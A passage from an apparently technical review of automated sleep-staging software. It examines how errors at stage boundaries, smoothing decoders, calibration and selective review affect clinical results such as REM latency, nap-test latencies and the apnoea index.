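Phyo and colleagues trained their network, TransSleep, with two extra tasks, one on confusable stages and one on stage changes. The network uses its provisional stage probabilities for an epoch to compute a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each feature, so that features that help distinguish the likely stages can count for more.

On the 20 sleepers of the smaller Sleep-EDF collection, TransSleep had an accuracy of 86.1% and an F1 for N1 of 0.56. XSleepNet, which has no such training, reached 86.3%, so TransSleep had no advantage in overall accuracy. The separate result for transition epochs covers only one sleeper. The collection has 42,308 epochs, or about 2,100 per person. If this sleeper was typical, about 370 of those were transition epochs, and the lower error rate means about eight fewer scoring errors.

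*NanoSleep* (Hossain and Kshirsagar, 2026) combines several remedies in a network of only 0.35 million weights, small enough for a wearable device. The training penalty counts rare stages more heavily, shrinks for epochs the network already scores with confidence, and doubles at stage changes. A decoder then uses a learned five-by-five table of transition scores to pick the best sequence of stages for the whole recording, much as a hidden Markov model does. The decoder is designed to remove a single W epoch inside a long period of deep sleep.

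For a short awakening, the doubled penalty trains the network to label the W epoch correctly, but the decoder then deletes that label unless the score for W is high enough. The doubled penalty also puts the most training weight on the least reliable labels, because scorers disagree most on the labels nearest to stage changes.

*StageGuard* also works as a decoder and can follow any network that outputs stage probabilities. It forbids a change of stage until the sleeper has spent a set minimum number of epochs in the current one. It allows rare changes but gives them a probability of 0.001. It also penalises a return to a stage that the sleeper left within the past few epochs, which is what happens after a brief awakening. During training, a further penalty discourages the network from predicting rare changes.

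The data are an odd fit for the claim that this helps sleep scoring in general:

| Recordings | Signals | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| 16 mice, 24 hours each | EEG and muscle tone, in 4-second epochs | Wake, non-REM, REM |
| 31 adults | Wrist movement | Wake, sleep |
| 25 adults from the Sleep Heart Health Study | Heart and breathing signals | Wake, non-REM, REM |
| 32 people in a sleep laboratory | Radar | Wake, non-REM, REM |

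StageGuard's only EEG data came from mice, and none of its tests separated N1, N2 and N3. It has therefore not been tried on the boundaries that cause most of the difficulty in human scoring.

Within those limits, the decoder cut rare stage changes from between 3.6% and 12.3% of neighbouring pairs of epochs to between 0.1% and 0.8% across six networks. Total stage changes fell by more than half, and accuracy usually rose slightly. In the mice, the average error in the number of awakenings dropped from 15.1 to 3.2, so most of the awakenings it removed were false. This is evidence in favour of smoothing, at least for healthy animals.

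However, the experts' scoring contained 2.1% rare changes, so the output was more regular than the sleep they scored. The list of rare changes is also debatable because it includes every change from REM to non-REM, although healthy sleepers leave REM several times a night and don't always wake when they do.

StageGuard's developers report that their default setting kept 91% of the rare changes that experts had marked in the Heart Health recordings. This is hard to reconcile with another figure they report, that rare changes made up 0.1% of pairs in one network's output on the same collection. If experts marked rare changes in 2.1% of pairs, that output could contain at most about a twentieth of them. Either the experts' rate was much lower in these 25 people than in the data overall, or the 91% describes something other than the complete system.

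The StageGuard paper says the method should not be the default for some patients. In narcolepsy, a direct change from W to REM is a diagnostic sign, and the decoder is designed to discourage that change. The paper also lists REM sleep behaviour disorder, the sleep of babies and children, and severely broken sleep, and advises using the network without StageGuard when the rare changes are the question. A sleep clinic often doesn't know in advance which patients those are.

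### Longer sequences and pre-training

Developers have kept lengthening the context. *Transformer-Based Sleep Stage Classification Enhanced by Clinical Information* (2025) describes the progression from networks that scored epochs almost in isolation to L-SeqSleepNet, which uses about 90 minutes (a whole sleep cycle), and reports consistent gains. *On Sleep-Wake Disorder Identification from Polysomnographic Representations* (2026) still uses SleepTransformer, running it on 35 epochs, or 17.5 minutes, although the model's developers had found that 21 epochs worked best.

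Most of the benefit may be plain smoothing. *Rethinking Random Transformers* tested this by putting a transformer with random weights, never trained, on top of a fixed epoch encoder. On the 20-person Sleep-EDF collection, accuracy was 68.0% with no sequence model, 72.9% with the untrained transformer and 77.3% with a trained one. Its explanation is that random attention relates the epochs of a sequence roughly like this:

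K ≈ C₀ × (the same value for every pair of epochs) + C₁ × (the similarity of the two epochs' features)

The C₀ part pulls all epochs towards the average of the sequence, which suppresses isolated errors. The C₁ part gives similar epochs extra weight, so the smoothing is weaker across a clear change of stage. But an epoch that contains two stages resembles the epochs on both sides, so the C₁ part helps little there.

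The paper concludes that architecture, not learning, provides most of the gain. But the untrained transformer accounts for only 4.9 of the 9.3 points, barely more than half. A temporal convolutional network, another kind of sequence model, gained 0.1 points untrained and 7.4 after training, so learning can also provide most of the gain. The fixed encoder was weak by current standards, which left many isolated errors for smoothing to remove. The models were also tested on only two of the 20 people.

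If long context mainly smooths predictions, it should help most inside long stretches of one stage. A result from video rather than EEG fits this. *Subject-Relative Micro-Motion and Sleep Dynamics for Near-Infrared Video Sleep Staging* (2026) compared sequence models that read a whole night of video-based features. The best model beat the others in every class, and its advantage was clearest in deep sleep, which tends to come in long unbroken periods.

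Overall accuracy can rise without any improvement at stage transitions. If a fifth of epochs are transition epochs, raising accuracy on the others from 90% to 92% adds 1.6 points overall.

Foundation models for EEG are pre-trained on very large and varied collections of recordings, then adapted to tasks such as sleep staging. *StageGuard* suggests adding its decoder to these models because they do not explicitly contain the constraints of sleep, but it tested the decoder only with six conventional networks. In principle, a better epoch encoder could help at stage boundaries by recognising a faint spindle or a short run of slow waves.

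Smaller-scale pre-training has mostly helped where data were scarce. Phan, Mikkelsen and colleagues trained SleepTransformer on about 4,000 Heart Health recordings, then adapted it to the 78 people in the larger Sleep-EDF collection. Accuracy on that collection rose from 81.4% to 84.9%, and F1 for N1 rose from 0.40 to 0.49. In the children's study, which had 440 training recordings, the same kind of pre-training gave mostly marginal gains.

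All six networks in that study had this pre-training when Phan and colleagues examined their shared errors, which still lay closer to stage changes than the rest. Phan and colleagues concluded that the two-step design of epoch and sequence encoders probably had little room left for improvement, and recommended that developers look for entirely different approaches.

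## Do boundary errors change clinical results?

An error at a stage boundary matters to a patient only if it changes a result the doctor acts on. Total sleep time, the minutes in each stage and the number of breathing pauses per hour all depend on hundreds of epochs, so a few wrong labels have little effect. Sleep latency and REM latency depend on when the first epoch of sleep or REM is scored, so a single wrong label can change either by an hour. The risk is greatest for patients whose results are near a diagnostic threshold and those whose sleep differs from the recordings used to train the program.

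### Why totals survive many errors

Each wrong label changes total sleep time by at most half a minute, and errors in opposite directions cancel. Over a night:

error in total sleep time = 0.5 minutes × (W epochs scored as sleep − sleep epochs scored as W)

In *YASA automated sleep staging performance across seven nights*, which studied healthy young adults, YASA scored about 7,400 W epochs as sleep and about 7,200 sleep epochs as W over 483 nights. That is about 15 errors in each direction per night. Because these errors almost cancelled, the average error in total sleep time was well under a minute. The errors would have been less balanced on single nights.

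How well the errors cancel depends on how long the sleeper is awake. YASA scored 19% of W epochs as sleep and 1.8% of sleep epochs as W, so the errors cancel when the sleeper is awake for about 9% of the recording. The last column of this table applies the same rates to a hypothetical patient with insomnia who lies awake for two and a half hours.

| | Average night in the study | Invented patient |
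|---|---|---|
| W epochs | 79 | 300 |
| Sleep epochs | 813 | 700 |
| W scored as sleep | 15 | 58 |
| Sleep scored as W | 15 | 13 |
| Error in total sleep time | about 0 | 22 minutes too long |

The error would probably be smaller for a real patient, because long stretches of W are easier to score than brief awakenings. But a program that misses a much larger share of W than of sleep will tend to overestimate how long poor sleepers sleep.

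Phan and colleagues measured errors of this kind on their 776 recordings of children. These are the results for their best model, the average of the six networks with EEG and eye signals:

| Measure | Children's average | Average error | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sleep time | 449 min | 5.5 min | 7.8 min |
| Wake after sleep onset | 42 min | 5.3 min | 7.7 min |
| Sleep efficiency | 81.8% | 1.0 points | 1.4 points |
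| REM latency | 221 min | 25.6 min | 51.1 min |

The errors must be in minutes, since 5.5 minutes out of about 549 in bed gives the 1.0 points reported for sleep efficiency. Total sleep time and wake after sleep onset have nearly the same error in minutes, but that error is 13% of the average wake after sleep onset and only 1% of the average total sleep time. A total is therefore reliable only if it is large compared with its errors.

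The error in REM latency is almost five times the error in total sleep time. The standard deviation is twice the average error, which suggests that the program was nearly right on most nights and very wrong on a few. The average REM latency of 221 minutes is long, probably because Phan and colleagues counted from the start of the recording and not from sleep onset.

### The first epoch of a stage

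In *Automatic sleep staging for the young and the old* (Baumert, Hartmann and Phan, 2023), a network trained and tested on children had a median error in REM latency of only −0.2%, or about half a minute. But in a quarter of the recordings, the latency was at least 18% too short, about 40 minutes for an average child. Overestimates were rarer, and the latency was more than 0.3% too long in at most a quarter of the recordings.

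This lean towards short latencies follows from the definition. REM latency ends at the earliest epoch scored as REM, so one false REM epoch anywhere before the true start gives a shorter latency, and nothing later in the night can correct it. Missing the true first epoch usually costs only half a minute, because the next REM epoch takes its place. Suppose that REM sleep really begins after 90 minutes, or 180 epochs, and that a program wrongly scores one in 500 of those epochs as REM. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

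1 − (1 − 0.002)^180 ≈ 0.30

The program would be right about REM on 99.8% of these epochs and still report too short a latency on nearly a third of nights. In practice, false REM epochs probably come in runs, which would lower the share of affected nights.

A slightly misplaced boundary causes much smaller errors. *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson's disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder* (Strøm, Skjærbæk and colleagues, 2026) adapted U-Sleep to patients with these conditions and compared 1,017 REM periods that both the program and a human scorer had marked. On average, the program started these periods 0.61 epochs (18 seconds) earlier than the scorer and made them 1.18 epochs longer. Shifts of that size cannot produce an average error of 25 minutes in REM latency, so the large errors must come mainly from REM epochs that the program scored well before the true start,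 or from whole REM periods that it missed.

Sleep latency has the same weakness because it usually depends on N1, the stage people find hardest to score. *Polysomnography in Transition* cites a meta-analysis in which human scorers had a kappa of 0.24 for N1, and argues that sleep latency must be similarly uncertain. The evidence from overnight recordings is more reassuring. In *Methods for home-based self-applied polysomnography*, a second technician rescored 45 home recordings, and the intra-class correlation between the two scorings was 0.95 for sleep latency, about the same as for total sleep time (0.96). That statistic is high whenever patients differ from one another much more than the scorers do, so it can hide a few disagreements of several minutes, which matter when a patient's sleep latency is close to a threshold.

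### Higher accuracy, same clinical numbers

Since a latency depends on so few epochs, a program can improve its overall accuracy without improving its latency estimates. Phan and colleagues found that averaging the six networks raised accuracy significantly but did not always significantly reduce the errors in the four clinical measures. With eye signals included, SleepTransformer was slightly less accurate than XSleepNet2 (87.8% against 88.2%) but had a smaller average error in REM latency (26.4 minutes against 31.8).

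The same mismatch appeared in adults with insomnia. *Deciphering Insomnia* (Hanif, Aloulou and colleagues, 2025) compared five programs on the overnight recordings of 904 patients at a Paris hospital. Stanford's STAGES program ranked fourth, with an average F1 across stages of 0.54. Yet its sleep latencies followed the human scorer's most closely, accounting for 82% of the variation between patients (R² = 0.82). GSSC, which had the highest average F1, was best on wake after sleep onset, and U-Sleep was best on total sleep time.

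Training can also improve one clinical number and worsen another. When Strøm and colleagues trained U-Sleep further on patients like those they wanted to score, kappa rose from 0.66 to 0.74. The program had overestimated average total sleep time by 5.5 minutes compared with human scorers, and the gap shrank to 0.4 minutes. But average REM latency, which had matched the human figure to within 0.1 minutes, became 6.4 minutes too short. The earlier match was partly luck, because latencies on individual nights already differed significantly from the human ones.

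Phan and colleagues concluded from their agreement figures that current programs were probably ready for clinical use. Two years later, Baumert and Phan were more cautious after looking at the errors in single recordings. Baumert and colleagues found that REM latency and wake after sleep onset could be wrong by more than 100% in individual cases, and wrote that such errors raise serious questions about unsupervised use. The more cautious judgement has better support, because a doctor makes decisions from one patient's recording, not from the average of a test set.

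### A nap test near eight minutes

The multiple sleep latency test (MSLT) relies on latencies more than any other test in sleep medicine. Doctors use it to diagnose narcolepsy, a disorder of severe daytime sleepiness in which REM sleep often starts soon after sleep onset. The patient gets four or five chances to nap, two hours apart, on the day after an overnight PSG. A single epoch of N1 ends a nap's sleep latency.

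A test supports a diagnosis of narcolepsy when the person takes 8 minutes or less to fall asleep on average and REM sleep starts within 15 minutes of sleep onset in at least two naps. Early REM sleep on the night before can replace one of the two. *Subjective sleepiness and objective sleep propensity in adults with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, a 2026 study, used the same 8-minute limit and 15-minute window. *Perception versus polysomnographic assessment of sleep in CFS and non-fatigued control subjects* defines early REM sleep as at least one REM epoch within that window.

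Suppose that a patient has five naps, and that a program wrongly scores one N1 epoch 3 minutes into the fourth.

| Nap | Correct latency (min) | Latency with one false N1 epoch (min) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Average | 8.5 | 7.2 |

One false sleep epoch has moved the patient from above the 8-minute limit to well below it. The patient was awake for a total of 85 epochs before falling asleep in the five naps. Cutting 2.5 minutes from the time to fall asleep in any one nap would bring the average down to 8 minutes, and a single false sleep epoch at 65 of those 85 positions would cut at least that much. If the program had an independent 1% chance of mislabelling each W epoch as sleep, the chance of at least one false epoch in this test would be 1 − 0.99^85, or 57%.

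Smoothing causes the opposite error. If the patient had really slept for one epoch at 3 minutes and then woken, the correct average would be 7.2 minutes, but a program that tends to delete one-epoch stages would report 8.5.

Crossing the limit is not enough to diagnose narcolepsy. Of 802 nap tests in Cleveland Clinic's *Prior-night polysomnography predicts results from mean sleep latency testing*, 343 had an average latency of 8 minutes or less, but only 234 had early REM sleep in two or more naps. At least 109 tests with a short latency did not meet that REM criterion. In such patients, a short latency suggests idiopathic hypersomnia, another disorder of excessive sleepiness. If the invented patient had no early REM sleep, the false epoch would turn a normal test into one that supports a diagnosis of idiopathic hypersomnia.

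Laboratories can guard against stray epochs by using a second scorer. Under the Wisconsin Sleep Cohort's *Recording procedures scoring criteria and protocol* (2020), two people score each clinical nap test without seeing each other's results. If their latencies for a nap differ by less than 2 minutes, the laboratory averages them, and if they differ by more, the two scorers confer. In the example, the scorers would confer about the fourth nap because its latencies were 3 and 9.5 minutes. A clinic could use the same rule with a program as one of the two scorers.

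Errors during the test are harder to repair. Technologists normally end a nap 15 minutes after sleep onset, or after 20 minutes if the patient has not slept. If a technologist relied on the program's onset at 3 minutes in the fourth nap, the nap would end at 18 minutes. The patient actually fell asleep at 9.5 minutes, so the recording would contain only 8.5 minutes of sleep and would miss REM sleep that would have started 12 minutes after onset. Vendors already promote live scoring for these tests. The trade magazine Sleep Review reports that EnsoData's program scores sleep stages with a delay of seven to ten minutes, and the company's head of product management presents this as a way to spot early REM sleep and diagnose narcolepsy immediately.

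### Early REM sleep is easy to miss

Two tests of autoscoring in people with suspected or diagnosed narcolepsy found that programs often missed early REM sleep. *Automated vs. expert manual analysis of the Multiple Sleep Latency Test* (Tolson, Ruehland and colleagues, 2021) compared software from the equipment maker Compumedics with the consensus of two experienced scorers on 48 nap tests of patients referred for possible narcolepsy. The experts found early REM sleep in six naps. The software reported it in eight, but only one of those was among the experts' six. The software was also poor at detecting short average latencies, though it correctly ruled out every test that was truly negative. The study had only six naps with early REM sleep and tested one older version of one program.

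The other test shows that a program can agree well with experts overall and still miss most REM sleep onsets in narcolepsy, where they matter most. *Automatic analysis of single-channel sleep EEG* (2021) tested ASEEGA, a program that reads a single EEG channel, on 95 patients with four disorders. Against the consensus of two experts, it scored 83.8% of epochs correctly in the 24 patients with narcolepsy, close to the 85.6% for all patients. Yet it missed 80% of the REM sleep onsets in the narcolepsy group. If an early REM period lasts 5 minutes, it takes up 10 epochs out of perhaps 900, so missing it lowers agreement by only about one percentage point. The study recommended ASEEGA as a complementary tool only after its detection of REM onset improves.

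ASEEGA had no eye or chin signal, so programs that use a full PSG may do better. Training on similar patients may also help. In *Improving automatic sleep stage scoring for narcolepsy through fine‐tuning*, Thrainsson, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on healthy people and patients with insomnia or sleep apnoea, then trained it further on a group that included some patients with narcolepsy and related conditions. Kappa rose from 0.72 to 0.75 on 23 other patients with narcolepsy or borderline symptoms. This increase could come from better scoring of long stretches of N2, so it does not establish that the network finds more early REM sleep.

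Some of the ambiguity at boundaries may be a sign of disease. In *Probabilistic sleep staging in MSLTs across hypersomnia disorders*, Hjuler Andersen, Brink-Kjaer and colleagues (2025) reported that microsleeps and mixtures of stages could be markers of type 1 narcolepsy, the form that usually includes sudden loss of muscle tone. A program that reports a single stage per epoch discards the mixtures, so a hypnodensity could be more useful for these patients than an accurate hypnogram.

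### An apnoea index near five

The apnoea-hypopnoea index is the number of breathing pauses and partial pauses per hour of sleep. *Polysomnography for obstructive sleep apnea should include arousal-based scoring* (Malhotra, Kirsch and colleagues, 2018) sets out the AASM's recommendation to treat patients with symptoms if their index from a PSG is 5 or more. The same threshold applies to a broader index that also counts some arousals caused by laboured breathing. Both indices are divided by total sleep time, so a staging error can change the result even if the program counts every breathing event correctly.

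Consider a patient with 35 events in 7.2 hours of sleep, and a program that scores 24 minutes of that sleep as W.

| Scoring | Events | Hours of sleep | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scorer | 35 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Program, all events kept | 35 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Program, events in the lost 24 minutes dropped | 33 | 6.8 | 4.9 |

In the second row, the patient crosses the threshold with no additional events. However, only events during sleep count toward the index. If the program also drops the events in the epochs it scored as W, and those epochs contain the usual number (about two in 24 minutes), the index returns to 4.9. The patient therefore crosses the threshold only if those epochs contained few events, or if the program or technologist counted the events before the staging changed.

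Moving the index across 5 also takes a large staging error. To undercount sleep by 24 minutes, the program has to score 48 more sleep epochs as W than W epochs as sleep. Bringing the index to exactly 5 takes a net 24 epochs, or 12 minutes, which is more than twice the average error in total sleep time for the best model of Phan and colleagues. In adults aged 75 or over, the mixed-age network of Baumert and colleagues had errors in total sleep time between −2.4% and +3.9% on the middle half of nights. An error of 4% in total sleep time changes the index by about 4%, so for most patients staging errors can move the index across 5 only if its true value lies between roughly 4.8 and 5.2.

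Measurements of the index itself support this. In the home recordings that a second technician rescored, the intra-class correlation for the index was above 0.98. *Validation of the Somnolyzer 24×7 automatic scoring system in children* found a correlation of 0.92 between automatic and manual values of the broader index, and cites 0.93 for the apnoea-hypopnoea index in an earlier study of adults. In the children, the correlations for minutes of N2 and N3 were lower, at 0.73 and 0.76. Correlation cannot detect a constant bias, since a program that added one event per hour for every patient would still have a correlation of 1. Even so, the index is one of the results that boundary errors are least likely to change.

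### Minutes of N1 and N3

Sleep reports list the minutes spent in each stage, and software errors in these figures look large. In adults aged 75 or over, the mixed-age network of Baumert and colleagues had a median error of −17% for N3, and the middle half of nights had errors between −52% and +23%. These adults averaged about 44 minutes of N3 a night, so that range is equivalent to about 23 minutes too few to 10 minutes too many.

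Trained people differ at least as much. Younes, Kuna and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine Rules*, had ten technologists from five academic laboratories score the same recordings of 70 women. For each recording, they measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the ten results. The gap averaged 11.1% of total sleep time for N1 and 14.4% for N3, or about 47 and 60 minutes in a 7-hour night's sleep. The largest N1 gap in a single recording was 39% of total sleep time.

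Younes and colleagues also compared technologists' N3 scoring with a computer measurement of slow-wave time. The scoring rule for N3 requires 6 seconds of slow waves in an epoch, but technologists assigned N3 when the measured time ranged from 3 to 17 seconds. The researchers called manual scoring of these stages "highly unreliable" and recommended research into better measures of sleep depth.

Boundary errors between N2 and N3 are the most common kind in YASA's confusion matrix, but they have little effect on diagnosis because narcolepsy, insomnia and sleep apnoea have no diagnostic cut-off in minutes of N1 or N3. The errors could still mislead a doctor who compares two nights. If a technologist scored the night before treatment and a program scored the night after, a 40-minute fall in N3 could come entirely from the change of scorer. Using the same program for both nights removes that problem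 as long as its bias is the same on both.

### Patients with broken sleep

Broken sleep has more stage boundaries, so a program has more chances to make errors. YASA agreed less with the technologist on nights of restricted sleep, even in healthy people. In the children Phan and colleagues studied, agreement tended to fall as apnoea became more severe, as it does in adults.

Smoothing tends to inflate total sleep time in these patients. Suppose a patient has 200 breathing events in 6.5 hours of sleep, an index of 30.8, just above the usual limit of 30 for severe apnoea. If the program deletes 30 real one-epoch awakenings, total sleep time grows by 15 minutes and the index falls to 29.6. Such errors do not cancel out, because the program seldom adds as many false brief awakenings as it removes real ones. U-Sleep showed a bias of this kind in the recordings of Strøm and colleagues, where human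 scorers marked an average of 146 stage changes a night, the original program 108 and the retrained one 128.

Scoring errors can also affect the diagnosis of REM sleep behaviour disorder, in which muscle tone persists during REM sleep and people act out their dreams. Most people with the disorder eventually develop Parkinson's disease or a related condition. Doctors confirm it from muscle tone during REM, so they need to know which epochs are REM. When the retrained U-Sleep scored an epoch as REM, the human scorer agreed 85% of the time. If the program scored 180 epochs in a night as REM, about 27 would be another stage, often with muscle tone that is normal for that stage. Including those epochs in the measurement could make a healthy sleeper look abnormal.

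Published agreement figures vary widely between disorders:

| Patients | Program | Agreement with human scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 87 sleep-clinic patients without neurodegenerative disease, Strøm and colleagues | U-Sleep, retrained | median kappa 0.75 |
| 36 with REM sleep behaviour disorder, same clinic | U-Sleep, retrained | median kappa 0.65 |
| Parkinson's disease without that disorder, same clinic | U-Sleep, retrained | median kappa 0.59 |
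| 24 with narcolepsy, *Automatic analysis of single-channel sleep EEG* | ASEEGA | 83.8%, kappa 0.78 |
| 24 with sleep apnoea, same study | ASEEGA | 87.2%, kappa 0.82 |
| 904 with chronic insomnia, Hanif and colleagues | GSSC, best of five | average F1 0.66 |

The ASEEGA figures look better in comparison because the program was tested against the consensus of two experts. It agreed with the individual experts on 78.6% and 75.0% of epochs, and the experts agreed with each other on 79.5%.

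*Altered heart-brain coupling in awake patients with isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder* (Bernasconi, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports lower agreement. YASA matched manual scoring on an average of 73.2% of epochs, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points. This average combines 13 patients and 23 healthy people, so it does not measure how much the disorder itself lowers agreement. YASA also used only one EEG channel. For a clinic, the large standard deviation is more worrying than the average, since it implies that agreement was near 60% on some nights.

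Agreement drops in disease partly because the recordings are harder to score. In Parkinson's disease, brain waves can be slow even during W, and spindles may be weak or absent, so the AASM signs are harder to find. Strøm and colleagues had a second person score 31 recordings without seeing the first scoring. Most of the recordings were chosen because the program and the original scorer had agreed poorly. Kappa was 0.54 between the two people, 0.59 between the program and the original scorer, and 0.58 between the program and the new scorer. On such nights, the program agrees with a person about as well as another person does, and the clinical result is uncertain whether a person or the program does the scoring.

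In insomnia, these errors can be large without changing the diagnosis. By the usual limits, which Hanif and colleagues used, a recording is abnormal if the patient takes more than 30 minutes to fall asleep, spends more than 30 minutes awake after sleep onset, or wakes over an hour too early. The best program's sleep latency had an R² of 0.82, which leaves 18% of the variation between patients unexplained. If the patients' latencies had a standard deviation of 40 minutes, the typical error would be about 40 × √0.18, or 17 minutes, enough to put many people on the wrong side of the 30-minute limit. But doctors diagnose chronic insomnia from the patient's complaints over at least three months, and 214 of the 904 patients had normal recordings.

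In the insomnia study, YASA had the lowest average F1 of the five programs, 0.52, and only 0.35 for REM, although Vallat and Walker wrote in 2021 that it matched human accuracy "no matter the population kind". Differences in equipment and in the single technician's scoring may account for some of this, but developers' tests on a few populations cannot support a claim about all of them. *Enhanced sleep staging with artificial intelligence*, a validation of another program, acknowledges this limit. All its recordings came from people with suspected sleep apnoea, and none turned out to have severe apnoea or another sleep disorder.

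### Ages missing from the training data

A program can also make more errors on people who sleep normally for their age if its developers trained it on other age groups. Baumert and colleagues pooled recordings from 1,232 children aged 4 to 10, 3,757 people aged 16 to 74 and 2,788 aged 75 or over. They trained the same network on separate age groups and on all of them together. On children's recordings, the network scored 88.9% of epochs correctly when trained on children, 78.9% when trained on adults and 87.5% when trained on all ages.

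The clinical measures suffered very unequally. These are the median errors in the children's recordings:

| Measure | Trained on children | Trained on adults | Trained on all ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sleep time | +0.1% | +1.9% | +0.1% |
| Wake after sleep onset | 0% | −33% | −1% |
| Share of N1 | +7% | −66% | −3% |
| Share of REM | +3% | +35% | +3% |
| REM latency | −0.2% | −72% | −0.3% |

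Total sleep time looks almost normal in the middle column, so a clinic that checked only that figure would miss the errors. REM latency was typically too short by 72%, or about two hours and 40 minutes for an average child. The adult-trained network scored far too much REM sleep, and some of the extra epochs came early in the night. A second network, DeepSleepNet, had similar problems, so the cause was probably the training data rather than the network's design.

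Automated scoring worked better for older people than for children. The network trained on younger adults scored 88.1% of older people's epochs correctly, almost the same as the 88.4% for the network trained on their own age group. REM latency estimates were also more reliable than for children, with errors of about one epoch or less on the middle half of nights. However, only 60% to 65% of N3 epochs were scored correctly, whichever group the network was trained on, perhaps because slow waves shrink with age and more epochs fall near the 20% threshold.

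Training on all ages therefore solved most of the problem for the typical child and barely worsened results for older people, but extreme errors remained in single recordings. Baumert and colleagues also left out toddlers and anyone between 10 and 16, whose EEG is still changing quickly, so a clinic that sees those patients needs separate evidence.

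## Can review be limited to the doubtful epochs?

Selective review works only if the epochs a program marks as doubtful contain most of its errors. In a test of SleepTransformer, the least confident 20% of epochs contained about 65% of its errors. Reviewing only those epochs would miss the other 35%, and experts often disagree about how to score doubtful epochs.

### Confidence, calibration and a threshold

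The simplest measure of doubt is the program's confidence, the probability it assigns to the stage it chose. The clinic picks a threshold, say 0.8, and a person checks every epoch below it. Some commercial software already supports this. Somnolyzer marks its confidence in traffic-light colours to direct reviewers' attention, according to *Validation of the Somnolyzer 24×7 automatic scoring system in children*.

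A confidence threshold of 0.8 has a clear meaning only if the program is calibrated, which means that its confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated program is right on 80% of the epochs it scores with a confidence of 0.8. If it is right on only 65% of them, it is overconfident, and a clinic that relies on the threshold will leave more errors unchecked than it expects.

Calibration alone is not enough, though. Suppose that two programs each score 85% of epochs correctly. Program A reports a confidence of 0.85 for every epoch. Program B reports 0.94 for 70% of the epochs and 0.64 for the other 30%, and is right exactly that often in each group. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only B gives a reviewer any idea where to look. The Brier score measures both qualities at once:

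Brier score = average over all epochs of (confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a program's confidence in the stage it chose and the outcome, which is 1 if the stage is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An error made with a confidence of 0.95 adds 0.90 to the sum before averaging, and one made with a confidence of 0.5 adds 0.25. Program A scores 0.13 and program B scores 0.11. Researchers can also compute the score from all five stage probabilities.

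YASA seems well calibrated on average. Vallat and Walker report a median confidence of 85.8% and a median accuracy of 87.5% across 585 nights. Nights with higher average confidence were also scored more accurately (a correlation of 0.76). Confidence and accuracy both fell as sleep apnoea became more severe.

In their work on SleepTransformer, Phan and colleagues used a different measure, based on entropy, which takes all five probabilities into account:

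entropy-based confidence = 1 + (sum over the five stages of p × ln p) ÷ ln 5

The confidence score is 1 when one stage has all the probability and 0 when all five are equally likely. The epoch at the start of this reference, scored N2 by a program with probabilities of 0.05, 0.36, 0.49, 0.02 and 0.08, gets 0.29. With a threshold of 0.5, about 10% of the epochs in a night needed checking, and fewer in the Sleep Heart Health recordings.

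A confidence threshold of 0.5 works poorly at boundaries between two stages. If the program gives N2 and N3 a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy-based confidence is 0.57, so nobody checks the epoch. A threshold of 0.6 would catch it, as would a threshold of 0.8 on the probability of the chosen stage. Phan and colleagues found that N1 made up most of the epochs below 0.5, so the reviewer would spend most of the time on the stage that human scorers agree on least.

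### What the least confident epochs contain

Phan and colleagues also ranked epochs by confidence and looked at those at the bottom. About 40% of the least confident fifth were wrong, and these were about 65% of all errors. The least confident half held more than 90%. Here is what that means for an eight-hour night of 960 epochs:

- A person checks 20% of 960, or 192 epochs.
- About 40% of these are wrong, which is 77 errors.
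- If 77 errors are 65% of the total, the program made about 118.
- The other 41 errors are among the 768 epochs that nobody checks, an error rate of about 5%.

Checking the least confident half would leave at most 12 errors among the 480 unchecked epochs. The reviewer would find one error for every two or three epochs in the first 192, but only about 29 errors in the next 288, or one for every ten.

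These numbers are approximate. They imply that SleepTransformer misscored 12% of epochs, which fits its 87.7% accuracy on the Sleep Heart Health recordings. But they come from a figure labelled as showing the larger Sleep-EDF collection, where its best accuracy was 84.9%. At a 15% error rate, the program would make 145 errors in the night. If it had still misscored 40% of the epochs selected for checking, 68 errors would remain among the unchecked epochs, or about 9% of them.

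Vallat and Walker set YASA's threshold for high confidence at 80%. On the 75 nights that five technicians had scored, the program was correct on 93.9% of epochs above the threshold and 64.1% of those below it. On the 585 nights from the collections that also supplied its training data, it was correct on 95.9% and 62.9%. The error rate among high-confidence epochs was therefore about 50% higher on the recordings from outside those collections (6.1% against 4.1%). A clinic's own recordings will also come from outside them, so 6% is the better guide to the error rate there.

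Vallat and Walker also compared YASA's confidence with the agreement among the five technicians. They report that unanimous epochs were four times as likely to have high confidence as low confidence. That ratio is misleading because far more epochs have high confidence overall, about 70% judging from YASA's accuracy. The technicians were unanimous on roughly two thirds of the high-confidence epochs and 38% of the low-confidence ones. So at least one technician disagreed with the others on more than half of the epochs that a reviewer would check.

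### Marking epochs by their distance from a stage change

The rule-based system by Liang and colleagues uses no probabilities. After a first automatic scoring, it looks for three signs that an epoch's stage is unreliable:

- The epoch is N2 or N3, and its slow-wave measurements fall in the range where the two stages overlap.
- It is fewer than six epochs from the nearest epoch with a different stage.
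- There are more than two stage changes in the 11 epochs centred on it.

A person reviews any epoch with at least two of these signs. In recordings of 30 people aged 18 to 24, the system marked an average of 26.8% of epochs for review, ranging from 15% in one sleeper to 46% in another.

Liang and colleagues treat epochs with a distance below six as unreliable, but they also write that about 95% of disagreements with the expert were in epochs with a distance of six or more, which contradicts that limit. They almost certainly reversed the inequality. Even with the inequality corrected, the statistic is less impressive than it looks, because between half and two thirds of all epochs are within five epochs of a stage change if the stage changes at 7% to 11% of epoch boundaries.

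The system's agreement figures are a better test. The automatic scoring matched the expert on 84.7% of epochs in the 15 good sleepers and 79.0% in the 15 poor ones, so it was wrong on about 18% overall. It was wrong on 11.3% of the epochs it left unmarked, which means nearly half of its errors were in epochs it treated as reliable. The table compares this with the programs that use probabilities. The YASA rows are rough because they combine median accuracies with means.

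| Program and rule | Epochs a person checks | Share of all errors found there | Error rate in the other epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SleepTransformer, least confident 20% | 20% | 65% | 5% |
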